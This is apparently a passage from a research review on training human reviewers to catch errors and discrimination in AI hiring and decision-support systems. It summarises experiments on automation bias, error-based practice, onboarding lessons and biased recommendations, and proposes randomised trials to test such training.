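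A study of teachers in Greece provides some evidence against relying on familiarity with technology. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly labelled the grade as a colleague's or an AI system's, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

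When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who believed it came from an AI. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points (0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This suggests that the recruiter may find an undeserved 2 for a nurse harder to correct when it comes from software, but may not have the same difficulty with an undeserved 5.

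Lack of knowledge can't easily explain these mistakes, because the list showed teachers which answers were correct. The AI label also explains only a small part of them. The harsh grade was three points from the fair one, and teachers left the equivalent of almost half that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. A course on automation bias would address the extra 0.3 points associated with the AI label, but not necessarily the other 1.4, which may reflect a more general reluctance to move far from a grade someone has already given.

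The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clear among teachers who reported high technological literacy (0.49 points) and those with postgraduate degrees (0.44 points), but small and not significant among teachers who reported low technological literacy. Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing subgroups, since some of the differences could be due to chance. Teachers also rated their own literacy, so the result could reflect confidence more than knowledge. Still, it gives employers no reason to assume that their most technically confident staff will be the best reviewers.

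The reason teachers deferred is less certain. Goulas and colleagues argue that a strict AI seems competent, and attribute about 73% of the effect to its perceived ability. But teachers rated ability only after they had graded the work, so they may have been justifying their grades. The paper's account of the ratings is also inconsistent, because it reports that teachers considered human graders more able than AI in both scenarios, but explains the harsh grades by saying the AI seemed more able.

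### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigns working reviewers to a compliance course or no course and then checks their ordinary work weeks later. Goulas and colleagues are developing a programme to train teachers in AI oversight and could run such a trial. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that training has to show people when their own judgement is likely to fail.

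An employer with 100 recruiters could run one too. It would choose 50 at random to take the course now and let the other 50 take it three months later. Six to ten weeks after the first group's course, it would mix ten seeded errors into each recruiter's normal workload, along with 100 applications whose scores an expert panel had confirmed. Recruiters would not know which cases were part of the test, and the employer would have to keep their decisions on seeded cases from affecting real applicants. It would then compare the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

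The trial would not need to be very large. Suppose the course raises the average catch rate from 40% to 55%, and recruiters' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A little over 40 recruiters in each group would then give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Qazi's group recruited between 44 and 72 physicians for each of its trials, so a research team or a large employer could run a trial of this size.

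Detecting harm would take more people than detecting the benefit, so a trial just big enough to find the benefit could easily miss a larger harm. Suppose the same course raises the false override rate from 5% to 7%, and recruiters' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with 100 confirmed scores per recruiter, the trial would need about 85 recruiters in each group to detect that increase. If the AI is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, the better catch rate would correct 7.5 more errors, but the extra false overrides would add 19.

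Trained recruiters might also pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues in the same office, which would make the course look less effective than it is. The employer could avoid this by assigning whole offices, instead of individuals, to the trained or untrained group, but would then need more recruiters to reach the same precision. Employers that use high-risk hiring software in the European Union have until December 2027 to ensure their reviewers have the necessary training. Those that cannot train everyone at once could choose at random who goes first. The main extra cost of the trial would be preparing the test cases.

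## Experiments in which trainees practise on the system's errors

Trainees can also learn about a system's errors by encountering them. They see a case with the system's output, decide whether to accept it, and then find out whether they were right. A recruiter might work through twenty old applications this way, reject a nurse with an unfamiliar job title because the system had scored the application 2, and immediately learn that the score was wrong.

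### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this kind of practice in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants monitored oxygen, pressure and other readings while doing two smaller tasks. When a part failed, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each shown for ten seconds.

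*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the first experiment, in which all 24 participants were told that the aid could fail and some also encountered false diagnoses during training. Those who had practised on false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told about failures, but they did not check the readings more often when the aid showed no alarm.

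It is less clear whether the practice prevented errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants, or about five people, accepted a false diagnosis. That is too few to compare the two kinds of training reliably.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then ran a companion experiment on missed alarms, again with 24 participants, one of whom they excluded. Everyone spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they all heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave this group feedback on their fault detection.

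The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid did not announce the tenth and the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last.

| Result in the test | Only told about failures | Also practised on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
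| Accepted the false diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first unannounced fault. In Skitka's experiment, none of the briefings reduced omission errors. The Berlin groups were very small (18% is two people out of eleven), but the difference is too large to be chance.

By the second unannounced fault, the other group had caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure during the test as the first group had learned from two failures in training. Training therefore mattered most for the first failure, which on a spacecraft could be fatal. A recruiter may never catch up, because nothing on the screen later shows that a rejected applicant was a good one.

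Practice on missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. Trainees learned to distrust the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis, although both came from the same aid. In the first experiment, by contrast, trainees checked diagnoses more but did not monitor more between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that practice helps only with the kind of failure practised, and that training should include failures of every function people rely on. A recruiter who has practised only on undeserved low scores might still overlook a missing licence that the software does not flag.

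### The effect of one early failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the same simulation to find out how long one bad experience keeps people careful. The 88 engineering students first practised for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute skills test. All were told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

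For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without an early failure accepted the final false diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (5%). Because so few students accepted it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 3 to 29 percentage points.

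The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Among students who worked through all twenty, those with an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others opened 92%. The gap lasted for the whole two-hour session. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly. Nobody tested them again a week or a month later, so the result doesn't show whether annual exercises would be frequent enough.

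Checking did not always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that proved it wrong. When the researchers questioned them straight afterwards, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. An employer that only logs whether recruiters open a profile would mistake the same behaviour for a thorough review.

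*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Consistent with this, two students still accepted the false diagnosis after an early failure.

The Berlin studies are indirect evidence about human reviewers of AI systems. The participants were students using a simple automated aid, and they had the skills and information to prove it wrong, whereas a recruiter may have neither.

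### Why trainees need the right answers

The simulation also gave students quick feedback. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red. Without such feedback, people may learn nothing from a system's errors, even when they encounter many of them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment was the same but without this feedback.

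Across the four experiments, people who received feedback showing the correct answers accepted advice from a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Those who received no feedback did so 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

Even with feedback, 61% of students in the first experiment adopted the assistant's view in the last conversation, which was about a question they had been unsure of. By then the assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, all of them corrected.

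These results are direct evidence on how people learn from an AI's mistakes, although the students were not reviewers and took no course. They suggest that a recruiter could use a match score for years without learning when it is wrong. Training on old cases with known answers could give recruiters the feedback they do not get on the job.

### Turning a model's errors into lessons

A trainee can practise on only a limited number of errors, and machine-learning researchers have tried to choose them systematically by finding the kinds of case in which a model often fails and building a lesson around each one.

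*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. In it, 150 people recruited online could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. One group first worked through nine examples, saw whether they and the AI had been right, looked at similar cases, and wrote down a lesson in their own words.

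Only 25 of the 50 people in that group wrote down the right lesson. Others wrote something too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was only good at musicians. The whole group averaged 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for an untrained group. Only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison may understate the benefit of training.

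People who had learned the right lesson scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who had not. This gap may overstate the benefit of teaching the lesson, because people who work it out themselves may be better at the task anyway.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version of the method, which has four steps and no longer leaves people to work out the lesson themselves.

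The first is to find the regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which people should change how they use the AI. The researchers need cases with known answers, people's answers without the AI, and a record of when people chose to rely on it. Software converts each case into a list of numbers so that similar cases lie close together, and then searches for neighbourhoods where a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would do better than people's existing habits. If each wrong decision counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the value of a rule is:

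gain = wrong decisions under current habits − wrong decisions under the rule

The software keeps a region only if the gain is large enough. It can also require that the region be neither too small nor too large, and that the same rule be right for most cases in the region.

Next, a language model writes a first description of the region, using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The software then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description. For one set of road images, the first description was a highway at night in various weather. After two revisions, it also specified that the highway was uncongested, which distinguished these images from the rest.

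In the third step, teaching, the trainee judges a case from the region with the AI's output on screen, then learns whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The trainee then sees the description, the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of further examples. The trainee repeats any lesson they got wrong.

The last step is to test people on new cases without feedback and compare them with others who skipped the lessons.

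### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole method on two tasks. In one, people decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. Each group had about 50 people.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
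|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | Not tested |
| People with AI, after the full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after the full lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, no lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |

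On the traffic-light task, the full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.1. Trained people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone, whereas untrained people using it did not. The trained group also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

All the groups had first read a fact sheet with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on certain kinds of image, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 90% when there were more than five. A good compliance course might include the same information, so the experiment is some of the best direct evidence that practice can add something to written facts. However, the participants were online workers looking at 20 photographs, not reviewers doing their jobs.

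It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. The group that received only practice and feedback, on regions chosen by another method, did not do significantly better than the untrained group. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the fully trained group's gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the 2.2-point gap between the practice-only group and the fully trained group is also well within what chance could produce, so the descriptions may have added little.

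The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful. The AI was also far better at the questions than the people were. Someone who knows no anatomy can only guess at the answer to an anatomy question, even if they correctly suspect that the AI got it wrong.

### Where the method breaks down for language models

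In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of the method to find out why it had failed on the exam questions.

They first asked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, and judged each group of similar cases by two numbers:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

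error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a hiring model makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Forty of the recommendations are for applicants with unfamiliar job titles, and the model is wrong about 25 of these applicants and right about 15. The group's coverage is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%, so a recruiter who learned this pattern would know where to find half the model's errors. The group's error ratio is 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7.

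Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three, and found some for every model they tested. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 38% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which contained 11%. On the exam questions from the earlier study, GPT-3.5 reached the cutoff in every mathematics subject and in two health subjects, so a lack of patterns did not explain the failure.

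The description stage was weaker. Stringham and colleagues used another language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well automatically written descriptions matched the known patterns. Descriptions rated 4 generally had enough detail to teach from, while those rated 3 often left out something important. Descriptions produced by the method Mozannar and colleagues used never scored above 3.25. Showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often worked better, with scores of up to about 4.5. The people in the earlier study may therefore have learned lessons that were too vague or partly wrong.

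Stringham and colleagues also measured success differently. The earlier study had counted correct final answers, which depend both on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong and on being able to do better. They asked people only whether they would use the AI for a given question, then compared that choice with how well the AI had done on that question.

Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, made this choice for 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then did the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. The same lessons had not improved people's final answers in the earlier study.

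The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time. The results also varied by subject, with accuracy rising from 13% to 87% on general facts but falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions they did not really fit. A recruiter who learns that the model misreads unfamiliar job titles might likewise distrust every score for an applicant from another industry.

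How well reviewers predict the system's errors is a sensible measure if they can pass doubtful cases to a specialist, because they do not need to know the answer themselves. It is less suitable for a recruiter who has to decide alone. Better predictions help that recruiter only if they lead to better decisions, and the exam questions show that they may not.

### Skill or suspicion

People may learn from practice only that the AI is bad. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people check AI output, cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose title states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". If training has that effect, it will raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

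The experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some support to this worry. When the assistant was right half the time, feedback made students less likely to give in when it disagreed with them. The share who gave in fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations. But in the final conversation, students in all the groups together were no more likely to accept its true claims (76%) than its false ones (82%). The students had learned how far to trust the assistant in general, but had not become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

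They had little chance to learn anything else, because the researchers had assigned the assistant's positions and its errors followed no pattern. The traffic-light lessons did teach patterns, and people who took them used the AI's answer for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% in the untrained group. Their accuracy also rose, and greater suspicion could not have produced both results.

In the Berlin experiments, trainees became wary of one function but not the other, a more selective response than general distrust. The researchers measured how often people missed faults and accepted false diagnoses, but not how often they rejected correct ones.

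If the exercises also included correct outputs, with feedback on those too, an employer could see whether trainees were becoming more skilled or only more suspicious of the system.

### When the model changes

Lessons about a model's errors can go out of date whenever the software company updates it, as Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in their first paper. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had different numbers of failure patterns on the same mathematics problems, and trainees who moved from one to the other would have remembered several warnings that no longer applied.

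Following an outdated rule can lead to more errors than having no rule. In the hiring example, suppose that recruiters learn to reverse the model's recommendation for all 40 applicants with unfamiliar job titles. They correct 25 errors and add 15 new ones, which lowers the total from 50 to 40. An update then cuts the model's own errors on these applicants from 25 to five, and its total from 50 to 30. Recruiters who still follow the old rule correct those five errors but add 35, which raises the total to 60.

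A rule to check these cases more carefully would stay useful longer than a rule to reverse the AI's answers. It would also suit patterns near the cutoff that Stringham and colleagues used, where the model is still right two times out of three. Telling people to ignore the AI in such cases helps only if they are right more often than that on their own.

Error patterns may also become harder to find as models improve. In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI partly because a real, highly ranked model had only a few small regions of error. The language models in the later studies are several generations old. If a newer system's remaining errors are rare and scattered, employers may not have a short list of patterns to teach.

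### The cost of known errors

Practice also requires errors that somebody has already identified. Suppose an employer wants 50 real errors for its exercises and its hiring model is wrong in 5% of cases. An expert panel would have to judge about 1,000 applications to find them, which would take roughly 167 hours at ten minutes each. If the model were wrong in 1% of cases, the panel would need more than 830 hours.

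Some methods need further data. Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people judge traffic-light images with and without the AI before they could design any lessons. Budget limits also made them drop one of the groups from the exam-question study. Stringham and colleagues spent $390 on their 20 participants. They first tried recruiting online, but trusted only two of the six people in a pilot to have understood the task.

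An employer can save money by inventing errors, as airports do when they show screeners images of bags containing fictional threats. But the Berlin results suggest that practice on an invented kind of error may not protect against a different, real one. Collecting past overrides and complaints is also cheap, but it mainly yields errors that somebody has already noticed. Stringham and colleagues point out that trainers can't teach a failure pattern that is missing from the data.

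## Experiments on discriminatory recommendations

Reviewing for discrimination is often harder to practise than spotting a plainly wrong score, because discrimination can consist of many recommendations that each look acceptable. Reviewers see one application at a time, but the unfairness is in how the system treats one group compared with another.

### A pattern that no single file contains

Suppose a hiring system recommends 60% of male applicants and 48% of equally qualified female applicants. Out of every 100 women, it rejects 52. If it recommended women at the same rate as men, it would reject 40, so 12 women miss out because of the bias. Nothing in the files distinguishes those 12 from the other 40, and a recruiter who opens any of the 52 files may find a reasonable ground for the rejection.

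The recruiter could try counting instead. How far a difference between two percentages typically strays from its true value by chance is called its standard error:

standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recommendation rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. With 25 men and 25 women, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, larger than the 12-point gap. There is roughly a one-in-four chance that the women in such a sample are recommended at least as often as the men. With 500 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to about 3 points and the gap is clear. An employer wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level would need about 270 applicants in each group.

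A handful of files does not contain enough information to show this pattern, so no course can teach a reviewer to see it there. Twenty recruiters who each handle 25 men and 25 women have enough cases between them, but only if somebody combines their records. Even then, the employer might not act, because the women's rate is exactly 80% of the men's and the system would just meet the provider's target in Laux and Ruschemeier's example.

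### Fourteen pairs out of fourteen

People need fewer cases to detect a stronger bias, but they can still miss it. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked participants to act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates 60 times. Participants chose without AI for the first 20 pairs, saw an AI's recommendations for the next 20, and chose without AI again for the last 20. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education.

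Fourteen of the 20 pairs with recommendations consisted of a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI recommended the man every time to some participants and the woman every time to the others. An AI picking at random between equally good candidates would favour the same gender in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 attempts, so the participants had plenty of evidence of bias.

Afterwards, Kuhl and Bush asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the AI. Only eight of the 294 mentioned any systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at the AI's logic, suggesting for example that it valued education highly or preferred the candidate on the left. The question was open-ended and optional, so some people may have noticed the bias without reporting it, but an employer would not have learned about it from them either.

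When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time. Their later choices without the AI also changed, much as Vicente and Matute's participants kept repeating their AI's mistakes. Participants who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender the AI favoured, while those who had also read a short explanation (for example, that the other candidate would have won with a higher education score) shifted away from it. The difference was statistically significant but came from only 130 participants, and the researchers had not predicted the reversal.

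A course could teach reviewers to keep a tally, which would have revealed the AI's discrimination in these 14 pairs. A tally would be far less useful to a recruiter whose software recommends 60% of men and 48% of women.

### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explicitly told people that the AI assisting them could discriminate. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

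The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game about repaying a loan. The human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI and 477 had a "generic" one. Both AIs predicted performance from an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

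Professionals with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while those with the fair AI read that relying on it ensured they would not. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for instance with two plus signs for being a man and two minus signs for being a woman. These professionals could see the discrimination in the individual case and did not have to find a hidden pattern. Few compliance courses could give reviewers such specific information about the tool they use, or give it so close to the decision.

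The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. With either AI, even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. All users of the generic AI had received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed it more without one.

This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, professionals' choices disadvantaged both women and Italians. Reviewers who accept only a little of a system's advice can therefore pass on its discrimination.

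Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred one gender or nationality tended to choose it, and this tendency was about as strong with either AI as without one. This is mildly reassuring, because Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that prejudiced people might use even a fair AI to discriminate more precisely.

The warning may have had less effect because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, even if it was the discriminatory one. Employers can create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

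They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their AI-assisted decisions were right. A course could provide the guidance if the employer had decided when reviewers should override the AI. The feedback has to come from records of what happened to the applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training reviewers in fairness norms but did not test any training.

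### Three official summaries of one experiment

The Commission's summaries of these results differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were "just as likely" to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Knowledge4Policy's *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a Commission project page, has almost the same wording as the 2025 summary.

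Someone who read only the 2024 version would probably conclude that human prejudice was the main problem and that the AI hardly mattered, while someone who read only the 2025 version might think that professionals obediently accepted a biased system. The data fit both descriptions because people followed the two AIs at equally low rates. The conference paper concludes that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the 2024 summary leaves out that the generic AI shifted choices against women, the most important result for a law that relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

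### Equally qualified candidates

People followed a biased AI far more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants who didn't choose him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

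The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Some had no racial preference, some had a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, and some had a severe bias, with recommendations for only one group. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, were as follows.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
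|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They could not have detected it, because each made only one decision with the moderately biased AI, and the bias appeared only when its recommendations were compared across participants.

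Even the severe bias was hard to detect from a single recommendation, because an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two from the same group one time in three. Participants also lost nothing by accepting a biased recommendation, since all four men could do the job. This probably explains much of the contrast with the professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose among applicants with different education and other characteristics and whose own pay depended on the choice. An employer that checked the Washington decisions one by one would have found qualified people on every shortlist and no errors.

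Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Their choices changed by an average of 4% when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, with White men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, but by 49% when the bias ran the other way. They may have recognised only the kind of discrimination they expected. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a course with only familiar examples could leave reviewers unprepared for an unusual bias. Neither hiring experience nor self-reported knowledge of AI in hiring helped predict people's choices.

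*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary by the researchers, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate an AI's biases. The experiment is good evidence about mitigation, but it did not directly measure whether participants had identified the bias, which is what Kuhl and Bush asked about.

### A five-minute test before screening

The Washington experiment also included an implicit association test, which many employers already use in training. People taking such a test quickly sort words or pictures by pressing keys, and their speed is used to infer which ideas they associate with each other. This one covered race and social status and took about five minutes. Some randomly chosen participants took it before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards.

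The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias "dropped 13%" when people began with the test, and suggested that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The paper itself reports a narrower result, that participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype. They chose Black and Hispanic men more often for high-status jobs and Asian men less often for low-status ones. The test significantly changed how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs (*p* = 0.006), but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant.

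People can also choose against a stereotype and still be biased. If an AI recommends only Black men for a high-status job, a participant who has become more willing to choose Black men will follow its bias more closely. The 13% figure is an average across all the recommendation conditions, including the one with no recommendations. Wilson and colleagues report no significant evidence that the test weakened the AI's influence on people's choices.

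The change looks more like the effect of a reminder than of training. The test taught participants nothing about hiring or how an AI can fail, and their scores did not predict their choices. It may simply have made them think about race. It may also have revealed the study's real purpose, since the researchers had told participants that they were interested in efficiency and in whether AI recommendations resembled human ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of reminding people about stereotypes might work as well.

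Participants screened the résumés in the same session, which lasted about 25 minutes, and nobody tested them again later. To be useful, an effect of training would have to last until an ordinary working day, and studies of police implicit-bias training are a better test of whether it does. If the test works only as a reminder, an employer would have to repeat it shortly before each round of screening, and recruiters might soon stop paying attention to it.

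### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can also make a fair system's results unfair by accepting its low scores more readily for some people than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested this by asking Dutch participants to play school board members and choose which of three teachers would lose their job. Each teacher had a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that was supposed to predict future performance.

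The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. The lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one. The researchers then counted how often participants followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dismissed, Dutch surname | Dismissed, Moroccan surname |
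|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens, March 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants, February 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Most participants disregarded the low score. Among citizens, 12.3% followed it when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Their evidence for it is fairly weak, since the gap is significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04). Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. For the algorithm's scores, the gap was one percentage point. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show how selectively people follow advice from AI.

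Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, following the low score for 5.0% of teachers with a Moroccan surname and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account, and the scandal hit families of foreign descent especially hard.

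Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given answers they thought would look good, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government. Nobody had run the same experiment with civil servants before the scandal, so part of the difference could also arise because civil servants differ from the general public.

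If the civil servants did learn from the scandal, their behavior is an encouraging sign that awareness can change decisions. But they had lived through months of news coverage and the fall of a government, a far stronger lesson than a slide course. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could not tell how long the effect would last. Treatment was also still unequal, since a teacher with a Dutch surname was now more likely than one without to lose her job over the same low score. A course that made reviewers anxious about one kind of discrimination could cause a similar overcorrection.

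An employer would find it very hard to detect either bias in its own records. Even with 792 decisions by the citizens, the 3.7-point gap was less than twice its standard error. An employer would need more than 1,000 decisions about people with low scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

### What to give the reviewer and what to count

A single reviewer is well placed to catch unfairness that is visible in an applicant's file. A recruiter can notice that the software has failed to recognise a foreign qualification, or that its explanation lists an applicant's gender as a reason for her low score. Courses can teach people to look for these signs. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that seeing them may not be enough, so an employer should also specify what recruiters do when they find one. For example, it could require them to set aside and report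 any score that depends on gender, instead of letting them weigh it against the applicant's other qualities.

Someone with access to everyone's records should check for differences in rates, comparing the final decisions as well as the AI's recommendations, because reviewers can add or remove bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues, recommends auditing outcomes after human review and monitoring decisions where reviewers overrode the AI. Telling reviewers about the results might help, since participants in *Michael is better than Mehmet* relied less on biased recommendations once they had noticed the bias.

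A gap in recommendations found through monitoring may have a legitimate cause, because real groups of applicants, unlike the men and women in the example, may not be equally qualified. An employer can avoid this problem when testing the AI by submitting each application twice with only the name changed. To test its reviewers, it can put different names on otherwise identical test applications and distribute them at random, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did with the teachers. A small employer will rarely have enough decisions to learn much about its own reviewers, but a software provider could combine results from many customers.

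Even if monitoring reveals the 12-point gap, the employer still won't know which 12 of the 52 rejected women deserved a recommendation, and neither will a recruiter who rechecks the files with instructions to be more careful. The employer would have to get the system corrected or stop using it, and have people reassess the rejected applicants without seeing the scores.

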